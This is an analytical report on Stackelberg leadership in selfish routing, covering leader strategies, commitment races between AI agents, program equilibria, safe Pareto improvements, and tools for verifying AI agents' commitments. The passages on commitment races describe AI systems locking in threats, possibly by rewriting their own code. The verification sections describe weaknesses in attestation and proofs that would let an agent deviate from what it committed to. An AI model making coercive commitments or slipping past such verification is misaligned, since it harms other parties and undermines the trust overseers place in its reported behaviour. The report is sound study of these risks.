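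Restricting the latencies works better. For linear latencies and any number of origins and destinations, Karakostas and Kolliopoulos, in *Stackelberg strategies for selfish routing in general multicommodity networks* (2009), proved bounds for both LLF and Scale. Bonifaci and colleagues give a simpler proof of their bound for Scale, which is

(1 + √(1 − α))² / (2(1 + √(1 − α)) − 1).

This falls from 4/3 with no leader to 1.24 when the leader has 40% of the traffic, 1.13 at 75% and 1 at 100%.

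An example named after the mathematician Dietrich Braess shows that no strategy could do much better in every network. In it, the upper route has a link with latency x, then one with latency 1, and the lower route has the same two links in the opposite order. A shortcut with zero latency lets users combine the two links with latency x. Small users always take this zigzag route, so the leader can reduce congestion there only by keeping its own traffic off it. A leader with 40% of the traffic does best by splitting it evenly between the upper and lower routes, but the social cost is still 12% above the planner's.

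With linear latencies, Scale's social cost can be more than 1.12 times the best strategy's, although Bonifaci and colleagues conclude that it is always less. They divide Scale's worst ratio over all networks by the best strategy's ratio in Braess's network, but the best strategy may do better in other networks, so their conclusion does not follow from their bounds. One counterexample has two links with latencies 1.5x and 1, and a leader with half the traffic. Under Scale, the fast link's latency rises to 1, so the social cost is 1. Under LLF, the social cost is 0.875, so Scale's is 14% higher.

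A leader can also partly replace extra capacity. Roughgarden and Tardos compare the cost of selfish routing with the cost of the best routing for twice as much traffic. Bonifaci and colleagues show that a leader controlling a share α of the traffic can reduce that factor of 2 to 1 + √(1 − α) by sending a scaled-down copy of the best routing for the larger amount of traffic. When delays come from queues, doubling every link's capacity is enough to match the planner's original cost without a leader. If a leader controls 75% of the traffic and uses Scale, 50% more capacity is enough.

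A commitment can also raise the total cost, as Correa and Stier-Moses showed with their zigzag example. They and Swamy independently proved a bound for the case where the followers are small users. If the leader never puts more traffic on a link than the planner would, the ratio of the total cost to the planner's cost cannot exceed the price of anarchy for that class of latencies. LLF and Scale both meet this condition.

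Adding tolls can achieve the optimum when a leader alone cannot. Swamy shows that LLF combined with tolls produces the optimum in any network with one origin and one destination, and that no user pays more than 1/α times the planner's average delay. Tolls alone could also produce the optimum, but the amount a user pays may then have no such limit. A leader without tolls has the advantage of needing neither payments nor communication with the other users.

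### Indivisible jobs and large companies as followers

Fotakis proved in *Stackelberg Strategies for Atomic Congestion Games* that the 1/α guarantee for parallel links also holds when each follower has one indivisible job. Suppose ten jobs choose between a slow server with a delay of 1.05 and a fast one whose delay is a tenth of the number of jobs on it. All ten choose the fast server, for a total delay of 10. If a leader controls four of them and sends them to the slow server, the total falls to 7.8, and the lowest possible total is 7.75. Fotakis also analysed LLF and a randomised version of Scale for linear latencies in other networks. But the bridge example also applies to indivisible jobs and large players, so no general guarantee is possible for them either.

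One large follower is much easier to steer than a crowd. Korilis, Lazar and Orda showed in the 1990s that a leader facing a single follower can enforce the optimum, and that on parallel links even a very small leader can do so. Suppose every link carried the planner's load. A follower with little traffic would want to use only the fastest link, and one with more traffic would spread onto slower links. It would never want to send more than the planner's load over any link, because only a player with all the traffic would want to send that much. The leader can therefore work out the split the follower would want at those loads and fill the remainder of each link's load with its own traffic.

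This does not always work with several followers. Polpinit credits Korilis and colleagues with a strategy that enforces the optimum against any finite number of large followers, but Swamy describes their result as giving conditions under which this is possible. Pigou's network supports Swamy's description. If a leader with 0.4 of the traffic faces two companies with 0.3 each, both companies put all their traffic on the fast link even when the leader stays off it. The lowest social cost the leader can achieve is then 0.76, the same as against a crowd.

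### The helpful leader takes the slow link

Polpinit compares selfish, benevolent and malicious leaders in Pigou's network. The table gives the results, with simultaneous choice for comparison. The final row is this report's own calculation, made in the same way.

| Leader's flow | Other side | Leader's aim | Leader's flow on slow link | Leader's cost | Others' cost | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
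| 2/5 | One company | No leader, both at once | 0.07 | 0.289 | 0.489 | 0.778 |
| 2/5 | One company | Selfish | 0 | 0.280 | 0.510 | 0.790 |
| 2/5 | One company | Benevolent | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.750 |
| 2/5 | One company | Malicious | 0 | 0.280 | 0.510 | 0.790 |
| 2/5 | Crowd | Selfish | 0.20 | 0.360 | 0.480 | 0.840 |
| 2/5 | Crowd | Benevolent | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.360 | 0.760 |
| 2/5 | Crowd | Malicious | 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 1.000 |
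| 3/5 | One company | No leader, both at once | 0.27 | 0.489 | 0.289 | 0.778 |
| 3/5 | One company | Selfish | 0.10 | 0.475 | 0.338 | 0.813 |
| 3/5 | One company | Benevolent | 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.200 | 0.750 |
| 3/5 | One company | Malicious | 0 | 0.480 | 0.360 | 0.840 |

In every case, the benevolent leader puts more traffic on the slow link than the selfish one and has a higher cost. When the smaller company leads its larger rival benevolently, its cost rises from 0.289, its level when both choose simultaneously, to 0.400, an increase of 38%. The rival saves 0.139, and the social cost falls by only 0.028. The leader loses four units of its own time for each unit the total falls. The rival gains enough to compensate the leader and still be better off, but the model doesn't require it to do so.

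Helping a crowd of small users takes less sacrifice. By moving from its selfish split to the benevolent one, the smaller company adds 0.04 to its own cost and saves the small users 0.12. It will choose the benevolent split even if it values their time somewhat less than its own. If it minimises its own cost plus w times theirs, it puts 0.2 + 0.3w on the slow link, up to its total traffic of 0.4, so any w of at least two-thirds produces the benevolent outcome. A w of one-third gives a social cost of 0.79, more than halfway from the selfish outcome to the benevolent one.

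A leader can sometimes do deliberate harm with almost no increase in its own cost. When the larger company leads its rival, its cost under the most harmful commitment is only 0.005 higher than under the selfish one, and still lower than if both companies chose simultaneously. An agent indifferent to such a small difference could therefore raise the social cost from 0.813 to 0.840.

An AI agent that serves one company has no reason to follow LLF, which would send that company's traffic to the slowest links first. The guarantees in this section therefore do not apply to it, even if it controls the same share of the traffic as a benevolent leader and also moves first. In the earlier two-link example with latencies x¹⁰⁰ and 1, a benevolent leader facing a single large rival could keep the social cost at exactly the planner's level, while a selfish leader produces a social cost about 70% higher.

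## What if agents commit to rules, or several try to go first?

If a selfish leader commits to a rule for reacting to its rival, instead of to a fixed flow, it can remove the waste that leadership usually causes, though it may keep the whole gain for itself. If two agents commit as leaders, total delay can be much higher than with one leader. Agents can avoid this clash by reading each other's programs before acting, but most ways of doing so require them to agree on something beforehand.

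### Promising a reaction

In the two-link example, the leader put its whole unit on link 1 and the follower reduced its flow there to 1/2. A software agent could instead commit to a rule, such as putting only 3/4 on link 1 if the follower puts at most 1/4 there, and its whole unit there otherwise.

If the follower complies, link 1 has a latency of 1 and the follower's cost is 1/4 + 2 × 5/12 = 13/12. If it refuses, it faces the leader's full unit, and its best reply also costs 13/12. It therefore loses nothing by complying, and the leader can break the tie by allowing it slightly more than 1/4.

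| | Leader on link 1 | Follower on link 1 | Leader's cost | Follower's cost | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1.556 | 0.889 | 2.444 |
| Leader fixes its flow | 1 | 1/2 | 1.500 | 1.083 | 2.583 |
| Rule: 3/4 if the follower puts at most 1/4, otherwise 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1.250 | 1.083 | 2.333 |
| Rule: as much as the follower puts | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.500 | 0.833 | 2.333 |

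The social cost falls to the planner's 7/3. A leader that can only fix a flow has to crowd link 1 to push the follower off it, which wastes some of the time the link could save. A leader that commits to a rule only has to threaten to crowd the link. Whatever the leader does, the follower can save 1/4 by putting 1/2 on link 1. The leader keeps the rest, so it wants the total saving to be as large as possible. The maximum total saving is 1, so no rule can save the leader more than 3/4.

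The last row shows a gentler rule, under which the leader matches the follower's flow on link 1. The follower then receives half of the total saving, so it chooses the load that a planner would choose. The leader does as well as it would by fixing its flow, and the follower does better than when both choose at once. If the leader promises to send k times the follower's flow, for any k from 1/2 to just under 3, the social cost is again 7/3, and k determines only how the two divide the saving. If k is below 1/2, the follower doesn't have enough traffic to bring the load on link 1 up to the planner's level.

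### What a rule needs

Control theorists call this a reverse Stackelberg game, or an incentive problem. *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part I* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2012) surveys the field and lists road tolls and electricity pricing among its uses. The leader announces how its choice will depend on the follower's, then acts after the follower does. It must therefore be able to see the follower's flow in time to adjust its own. It must also know the follower's costs. If it underestimates what the follower can secure by refusing, the follower refuses and the leader has to crowd the link after all.

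The leader must also be bound to both the threat and the promise in its rule. If the follower defies the first rule in the table and puts 1/2 on link 1, the leader would rather put 3/4 there than carry out its threat. If the follower complies, the leader would rather put 7/8 there than keep its promise. Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981) warn in *Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability* that a follower may not believe a severe threat that would also hurt the leader. They look instead for rules, like the matching rule, that change the leader's action in proportion to the follower's deviation. Small mistakes also do less harm under such rules. If the follower puts 0.26 on link 1 instead of 0.25, the mistake adds 0.068 to the social cost under the threshold rule, but only 0.0016 under a promise of three times the follower's flow.

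A leader with more traffic can make a more severe threat. With 2 units, it could threaten to fill link 1 until that link was as slow as link 2. The follower would then gain nothing by staying, and the leader could have link 1 to itself. The follower's cost would be 4/3, compared with 13/12 when the leader fixes its flow.

A rule doesn't always restore the optimum either. In the earlier example with a shared cable, company A's private route had latency 10 and B's had latency 7. If A leads with a rule, it can keep B off the cable by threatening to put all 7 of its own units there, and the social cost falls to 59, the planner's optimum. If B leads with its best rule, it puts about 1.45 units on the cable and holds A to 2.77. The social cost is then 63.96, lower than the 66.00 when B fixes its flow but higher than the 63.44 when both choose at once. The planner would take B off the cable, but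 B would accept that only if A paid it.

In one example from the survey by Groot and colleagues, which does not involve routing, a leader uses a rule to lower its own cost at the follower's expense. The leader's best fixed choice results in a cost of 20 for the leader and 3 for the follower. With the rule, the leader's cost falls to 0 and the follower's rises to 25, so the total rises from 23 to 25.

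### Two leaders on one link

If two companies each send one unit of traffic over the same two links, each would like to fill link 1 and have the other adapt.

| | Company 1's cost | Company 2's cost | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, with an even split | 1.500 | 1.500 | 3.000 |
| Both choose at once | 1.556 | 1.556 | 3.111 |
| Company 1 commits, company 2 adapts | 1.500 | 1.750 | 3.250 |
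| Both commit to filling link 1 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 4.000 |

If both companies commit, link 1 becomes as slow as link 2, so they gain nothing from having it. This is a version of the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Committing beats waiting by 0.056 if the other company waits, but is worse by 0.25 if the other company also commits. A company should therefore commit only if it thinks the chance that the other will commit is below 2/11, or about 18%. If both commit with exactly that probability, neither can do better by changing its plan. The expected social cost is then 3.18, and both companies would be better off if neither could commit.

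The clash happens when each company expects the other to see its commitment and give way. If both commit at the same time and each knows the other is doing so, they are playing the simultaneous game, and each puts 2/3 on link 1.

Differences between the players may determine which one leads. Van Damme and Hurkens (1999), in *Endogenous Stackelberg leadership*, studied two firms that can each commit to a quantity early or wait. Committing early is riskier for the firm with higher costs, so they conclude that only the low-cost firm will do it. On a shared link, the player with the worse alternative corresponds to the low-cost firm, because it gains more from each unit it puts there. In the cable example, A should commit if it thinks B's chance of committing is below 27%, whereas the threshold for B is 7%. If A leads, the total delay falls slightly, as calculated earlier.

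### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a more general danger among agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and it will give in to credible threats itself. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to, because once it knows, it will adapt. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more first, but each gains by committing early, when it knows least.

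In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies. Both count a demand for more than a fair share as bullying, but they use different formulas for a fair split. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war neither wanted. The same could happen in the two-link example. Suppose the company with 1 unit thinks the saving should be shared in proportion to traffic, which gives it 60%, while the company with 2/3 of a unit thinks it should be shared equally. If each has committed to flooding link 1 unless it gets what it considers its fair share, both flood it. The social cost is then 2.778 instead of 2.333, and each company saves less than it would have under the other's idea of fairness.

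One objection is that costly fights over threats are rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system can make a drastic commitment by changing its own code, that others may find such a commitment easier to believe, and that concern for reputation may restrain AI systems less than it restrains people. He is not certain that the problem is big.

A follower also need not reward whoever commits first, and on a shared link, refusing to do so raises its own cost very little. When the leader puts its whole unit on link 1, the follower's best reply is to put 1/2 there. If the follower puts 5/9 there instead, its own cost rises by only 0.003, but the leader's cost goes back up to 14/9, the same as if it had not led. A leader that expects this response gains nothing by committing. But the follower must adopt this policy, and the leader must know of it, before the leader commits, so the policy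 is itself an early commitment.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about superintelligent AI, argued that such a system could escape the other side's influence by committing before simulating that side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

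Making commitments revocable may not help either. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, imagines two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if the demands were incompatible. But it might fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more, and so make its demand unconditional.

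### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz proposed a way to make commitments depend on each other. Each player submits a program that can read the text of the other players' programs before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player gains by submitting a different one.

With one unit of traffic each, both companies could submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, put 1/2 on link 1. Otherwise put 1 there." When both do, each has a cost of 1.5, as low as a successful leader's, without having to go first. The social cost is 3, the planner's minimum. A company that submits anything else faces the other's full unit on link 1 and has a cost of at least 1.75.

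Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. In this example, that means any outcome in which neither company's cost exceeds 1.75. In one such outcome, one company has a cost of 1.25 and the other 1.75, for a social cost of 3. In another, both companies put about 0.85 on link 1 and each has a cost of 1.75, for a social cost of 3.5. Conditional programs therefore make the optimum possible but do not guarantee it or determine how the companies should divide the saving.

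Programs that compare texts can also recreate the clash. If one company's program contains an even split and the other's gives its owner three-quarters of the link, the texts differ, so both companies fill link 1. Even an extra space would cause this. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle for this reason. They study programs that run the other program instead of comparing texts, so that two programs that act the same are treated the same. But two programs that simulate each other might never finish. The program in Oesterheld's (2018) *Robust program equilibrium* avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability and otherwise copying what the opponent does against it.

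All of this requires each agent to see the program the other will actually run, a requirement the next section examines. Visibility can also make outcomes worse, because readable code makes aggressive commitments more credible too.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Two companies that disagree about who would commit first can sometimes still agree on a deal that suits both. With fixed flows, an even split of link 1 gives each company a cost of 1.5, the lowest either could get by leading alone, so both can accept the split without predicting who would have led.

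This no longer works if the companies can commit to rules. A company that demands three-quarters of the link and gets it has a cost of 1.25, so one that expects to get it will refuse an even split. If both demand three-quarters, neither gives way and the social cost is 4.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, propose changing the outcome of a clash without changing the bargaining. A safe Pareto improvement changes a game so that every player does at least as well as before, however the original game would have gone. In their example, two countries both want a stretch of desert and leave the decision to expert representatives. If both send an army, they go to war, which is worth −3 to each. The countries instead tell their representatives to send no army, but to treat a double demand as if it were still worth −3. The representatives face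 the same choices as before, so they should make the same demands. If both demand the desert, there is no war and each country actually gets 1.

Two companies could treat link 1 in the same way. Their agents would declare their demands before sending any traffic. If only one agent demands three-quarters, its company gets that amount. If both do, each company sends 1/2 on link 1 but scores its agent as if the link had been filled. The social cost of a clash is then 3 instead of 4, and every other outcome stays the same.

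The argument assumes that the representatives ignore any option that is worse than another option no matter what the opponent does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. They must also care about their scores rather than the real delays, because a representative that knew a clash was harmless would demand more.

Owners can keep the clash costly without giving their agents different goals from their own. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) considers agreements in which the players' real payoffs keep the structure of the original game. Its theorems imply that payments between the two companies would not be enough here. The link already carries the best possible load whenever only one company demands three-quarters, so any change that helped one company in that case would hurt the other.

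Selling the surplus to an outsider would work if the companies can put a price on delay. They promise that if both agents demand the link, they will split it and pay the buyer the value of the time this saves, which is one unit of delay in total. A clash then leaves them as badly off as before, but the link is not wasted, and they share the sale price whether or not a clash occurs. A buyer who thinks a clash has a 10% chance should pay up to a tenth of that value. The buyer must have no influence over the agents, and the agents must not learn the sale price before they choose, since it would reveal how likely the buyer thinks a clash is.

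Each company also has to want to take part. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study programs that bargain as they otherwise would but renegotiate when the result would be inefficient. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, their main result is that, under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to use such a program, and none ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. On link 1, that would limit each company's cost after a clash to 1.75 instead of 2.

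Those assumptions are demanding. Each agent must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs, and it must not expect that rivals that refuse to renegotiate will bargain harder against agents that accept. There may also be several safe improvements, each better for a different company, so a milder form of the original dispute returns. The published result assumes that agents commit independently of each other. The center's unpublished work suggests that the core argument does not need this assumption, but the center has not yet established exactly what changes when one agent commits first and the other sees it.

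## What if the others cannot check the commitment?

If followers cannot check a commitment, they have little reason to respond to it, and the outcome tends to be the same as when everyone chooses at once. When a selfish leader tries to commit to a fixed flow, the total delay is usually lower if followers don't respond to the commitment than if they do. Followers may be unable to see the leader's choice, may see it with some error, or may doubt that the leader will stick to it. New tools can make an AI agent's commitment easier to believe, but most of them bind only one agent or program, and its owner may run others that are not bound.

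### The temptation to go back

In the two-link example, the leader announces that it will put its whole unit of traffic on link 1, and the follower cuts its own traffic there to 1/2. If the leader can still move its traffic, putting g on link 1 gives it a cost of g(g + 1/2) + 2(1 − g). This is lowest at g = 3/4, where it equals 1.4375, compared with 1.5 if the leader puts the whole unit on link 1 as announced.

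A follower that foresees this will put 5/8 on link 1, its best reply to 3/4. The leader would then prefer 11/16, and the follower would respond with slightly more than 5/8. Neither player wants to revise its choice only when both put 2/3 on link 1, as in the simultaneous game, so a follower that reasons this way ignores the announcement.

A follower that believes the bluff is better off than if the leader had kept its word. When the leader sends 3/4 on link 1 and the follower sends 1/2, the follower's cost is 0.958, compared with 1.083 under a kept commitment and 0.889 when both choose at once. The social cost is 2.396, lower than in either other case, because the total load on link 1 is closer to the planner's load of 1.

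A penalty could make the leader keep its commitment. If the follower sends an amount h of traffic over link 1, the leader saves h²/4 by switching from its commitment to its best reply. That saving is 1/16 if the follower has retreated to h = 1/2, and 1/9 if it has kept all of its 2/3 there. A penalty above 1/9, about 7% of the leader's total delay, is enough whatever the follower does. A penalty between 1/16 and 1/9 works only if the follower trusts it to work, because the leader will keep its commitment if the follower retreats and break it otherwise.

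Some commitments need no penalty because they are hard to reverse. A truck halfway along a road can't easily change routes, and some computing jobs have to run to the end once they start. An agent that can reroute data from one second to the next isn't bound in this way.

### Followers who see the choice only sometimes

Suppose the follower sees the leader's exact split with probability p and otherwise sees nothing. When it sees nothing, it guesses the split, and in equilibrium it guesses correctly. In the two-link example, the leader then puts 2/(3 − p) on link 1.

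| Chance that the follower sees | Leader on link 1 | Follower on link 1 | Leader's cost | Follower's cost | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.556 | 0.889 | 2.444 |
| 50% | 0.800 | 0.600 | 1.520 | 0.973 | 2.493 |
| 90% | 0.952 | 0.524 | 1.501 | 1.059 | 2.560 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.500 | 1.083 | 2.583 |

The leader's advantage shrinks gradually as the others become less likely to see its commitment. When they have a 50% chance of seeing it, the leader keeps 64% of its gain and causes 35% of the extra delay.

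Müller, Spiegel and Güth (2002), in *Noisy leadership*, tested this kind of partial visibility in experiments with two competing firms. As the theory predicts, leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see their choices. But followers who saw a leader take more than an equal share tended to produce slightly more than their best reply, which the researchers interpret as punishment. Leaders responded by taking less than the theory predicts.

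### Seeing with a small error

In theory, a small error in what the follower sees can reduce the first mover's advantage more than a large chance that the follower sees nothing. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise eliminates the advantage if nobody randomises and the follower always has a single best reply, because the equilibria are then those of the simultaneous game.

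In the two-link example, suppose the follower is sure that the leader will put 1 on link 1, but reads the leader's flow from a meter that is occasionally wrong. If the meter shows 3/4, the follower assumes the reading is wrong and stays at 1/2. The leader can therefore reduce its flow on link 1 to 3/4 without the follower reacting, so it will, and the follower should not have been sure. This argument holds only if the meter could show any reading regardless of the leader's actual flow. A meter that is never off by more than 0.01 would still reveal a reduction to 3/4.

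Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out randomised choices. They showed that his game always has another equilibrium, in which the leader randomises and the outcome is close to ordinary leadership when the noise is small. They also proposed a theory of how players choose between equilibria, which selects this one.

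Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, worked out both equilibria for a small game and tested which one people play. The leader chooses a large or a moderate quantity, and the follower gives way or stands firm. The table shows their earnings in German marks, with the leader's first.

| | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses large | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
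| Leader chooses moderate | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

Whatever the follower chooses, the leader earns 1.60 more with the moderate quantity than with the large one. When both choose at once, the leader therefore earns 3.20. If the follower sees the leader's choice, the leader can choose the large quantity and earn 4.80.

If the follower gets the wrong signal with probability ε, the leader in the randomised equilibrium chooses the large quantity with probability 1 − ε. A "moderate" signal is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower is indifferent between giving way and not. After that signal, the follower gives way just often enough to make the leader indifferent between its two quantities. It does so 49% of the time with 1% noise and 37.5% with 10% noise. The leader earns 4.78 on average with 1% noise and 4.60 with 10%, so it keeps most of its advantage.

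In the experiment, 120 economics students in Berlin played five rounds, each against a new opponent. They were split into three groups of 40, with no noise, 1% noise or 10% noise. In the noisy games, leaders hid their choice in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the signal on the outside was true. Followers responded before opening the envelope.

The number of leaders who chose the large quantity rose from 13 of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last with 1% noise, and from 7 to 14 with 10% noise. Huck and Müller then ran ten rounds at 10% noise with another 22 people, and 9 of the 11 leaders chose the large quantity in each of the last three rounds. In Bagwell's equilibrium, followers ignore the signal and stand firm, but across all the noisy games they stood firm after only 16 of 212 "large" signals. Followers mostly treated the signal as accurate,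 and leaders learned to rely on that.

### When looking costs something

The students had only two options each, while an agent that divides its traffic has a continuous range. The difference matters because a player with one clearly best choice has no reason to randomise. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Várdy (2005) studied rivals who spend effort to win a prize, where the second must pay a fee to see the first one's effort. They proved that going first has no value in such a contest, however small the fee. The second player won't pay because it can work out the first player's best choice without looking, so the first player can't influence it.

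The same holds in the two-link example. Whatever probability the leader assigns to the follower checking, exactly one flow on link 1 minimises the leader's cost. If checking adds to the follower's cost, the follower will not check, and each player puts 2/3 on link 1. Checking would save the follower little anyway, because if it expects the leader to put 2/3 on link 1 and the leader puts 1 there instead, it loses only 1/36 (about 0.028) by not adjusting. Randomising could still help a leader that has two separate choices of about equal cost, as happens near the threshold in the worst linear example.

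*The Fragility of Commitment* extends the result to standard models of firms that compete on quantity, which have the same arithmetic as the two-link example. It also shows that commitment regains its value if players tend towards their best choice but sometimes make mistakes. That assumption fits the Berlin students' behaviour better than full rationality does.

A follower also has a reason to observe the leader if doing so reveals something it could not have worked out. Morgan and Várdy cite a 1999 result by Maggi that commitment may regain its value when the leader has private information. They also show that going first keeps its full value if the second player sees the result of the first player's effort, which includes luck, instead of the effort itself, and the fee for observing is small enough. On a shared link, unpredictable traffic from other users could have the same effect as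 luck. A follower would then have a reason to measure the link's load, and that measurement would include the leader's traffic.

Other results also depend on details of the game. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the second player in a contest choose how precise a signal to buy, and finds a randomised equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) show that, except for special payoffs, at least one leader-follower outcome survives small noise. But in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, Bhaskar (2009) finds that randomising does not preserve the value of commitment for a leader that must first buy an essential input from a supplier that sets the price. An AI agent that rents capacity from a cloud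 provider could be in that position.

### What a failed commitment does to the total

In the two-link example, the extra delay caused by a selfish leader disappears if its commitment fails. But failure raises the total where leadership would have reduced it, so the 1% saving in the cable example disappears if company A cannot commit. The saving from the matching rule in the previous section also depends on trust.

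A benevolent leader may lose little, because an agent that minimises the social cost has less reason to undo a helpful choice. In Pigou's network, it would send the same traffic on the slow link even if everyone chose at once. Commitment matters more in the earlier example with latencies x, x + 1 and x + 2. There, a leader with a quarter of the traffic lowers the social cost from 18 to 17.625 by putting all its traffic on the slowest link. Once the small users have settled, it would prefer to move some of that traffic to the middle link. If it cannot commit, the social cost is 17.667, so commitment accounts for only one-ninth of the saving and the leader's aim of minimising the social cost accounts for the rest.

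A selfish company that only promises to help, by contrast, can gain by breaking its promise. Suppose the company with 0.4 of the traffic in Pigou's network promises a crowd of small users that it will stay off the fast link. It can then cut its own cost by 0.04 by moving half its traffic to the fast link, which raises the social cost by 0.08.

### Published code and attested hardware

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. An AI agent could try to earn that belief by publishing its code. A rival can easily read a few lines of code that fix a flow, but an agent built on a large language model is much harder to predict from its code, because its choices depend on its prompt and billions of weights. Publishing code also doesn't prove that the agent runs it. The paper notes that letting agents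 read each other's code has not yet found practical applications.

Attested hardware can show which code is running. A trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a computer, computes a fingerprint of a program when the program loads. It then signs a statement containing that fingerprint and a record of the program's output. A rival can compare the fingerprint with one it computes from the published code.

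*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to agents whose owners want to keep them private. A public program runs in the protected area and controls everything that the private agent sends and receives. In the paper's tests, verification caught every attempt to alter the program, the signed statement or the response. The protection made responses 25% to 38% slower, and producing each signed statement took another tenth of a second.

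For a routing commitment, the public program could contain the promised split and reject any other. The owner could then change the agent's prompt without changing the traffic. But if only the prompt contains the commitment, Jin and colleagues' system would not detect a change, because it takes the fingerprint before it loads the agent. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that checks a fingerprint of the prompt, model and tools just before the agent runs. That system does not check agents that the request reaches later in other organisations, so an approved agent might pass the decision to an unapproved one. The paper also tests the system only in a simulation, without hardware-signed reports.

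*AI Identity* (2026) notes that protected hardware runs whatever code it receives and cannot verify an agent's intent. Intent matters less for a commitment to a fixed flow, as long as the program controls the traffic. Jin and colleagues warn that a flaw in the public program might let the private agent bypass it.

A rival also has more reason to trust the leader's machine if someone else hosts it in a well-guarded data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025 that extract secrets from protected hardware through a device inserted between the memory and its slot. Both need physical access, which a leader has if it hosts its own machine.

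### Proofs of what a model computed

Cryptographic proofs can remove the need to trust the hardware maker. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system in which a provider first publishes a sealed record of its model's weights, hidden prompt and rule for choosing words. The provider can later prove, without revealing the record's contents, that it holds a computation that follows the record and produces a given response. Fixing the weights in advance matters because an ordinary proof of this kind shows only that some private weights would give the output (*Hollow-LLM Attack*, 2026).

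The proof allows some deviation, which is a serious weakness for a routing commitment. By default, Song's system accepts a response even if just under half of its tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces) break the rule for choosing them. A company could therefore change "1" to "0.75" in a much longer response. Song says that the system does not protect against small changes to the output. Lowering the tolerance to 10% makes proving take about 6.6 times as much computation and would still allow a single number to be changed.

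These proofs can also take too long for a follower that must choose within seconds. Song's system took about 450 seconds on a graphics processor to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, though checking a proof can take about 10 milliseconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older method took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method records the computation in about 6 milliseconds and checks only the values along a path through the neural network.

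Even with a perfect proof of what the model computed, the follower still needs evidence that the router carried out the model's decision.

### Deposits and enforced contracts

A leader could instead place a deposit with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out according to fixed rules. In the two-link example, a deposit worth just over 1/9 of a unit of delay would be enough. But the contract needs a reliable report of the leader's traffic. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes one method of checking AI computations, which assumes that at least one honest challenger will dispute a false result.

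The follower has little reason to object when a selfish leader retreats from its commitment, because the retreat lowers the follower's own delay. Once the follower has made its choice, both companies would prefer to cancel the deposit and let the leader retreat, so the deposit works only if they cannot cancel it together. Paying the deposit to the follower after a breach would give it a reason to report breaches, including ones that never happened.

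Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose to prevent a breach instead of punishing it. The agent runs inside a protected program called the Airlock and can act only through the Airlock's tools. Before each action, the agent must supply a formal proof that the action respects the contract. If the proof fails, the Airlock blocks the action. The Airlock can also hold money in escrow and release it once the agent proves it has completed the work. Unlike a smart contract, the Airlock binds actions outside a blockchain, so a routing contract could stop the agent from sending the instruction to retreat.

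Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds even if the agent is malicious, as long as the tools behave as described. The parties also have to trust the Airlock, which they check through attested hardware, and they have to write the right contract. A contract that required a flight and a hotel but not matching dates would allow a useless trip. Similarly, a routing contract that fixed only the share of the leader's traffic on link 1 would let the leader send less traffic overall.

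A contract can also protect its parties at other people's expense. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that credible commitments can make threats more believable and help agents coordinate in harmful ways, and they suggest that some contracts should require approval or disclosure. In the two-link example, a contract could enforce either the fixed flow that raises the social cost or the matching rule that lowers it.

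### Reputation

An agent that meets the same rivals repeatedly may keep its word without any technology to enforce it. Suppose the follower ignores all later announcements after one broken promise. In the two-link example, a leader that breaks its promise gains 1/16 once and loses 1/18 in every later round. It keeps its word if the chance of another round is always at least 9/17, or about 53%. But if one round has ten times the usual stakes, breaking the promise in that round gains the leader more than it would lose over eleven ordinary rounds.

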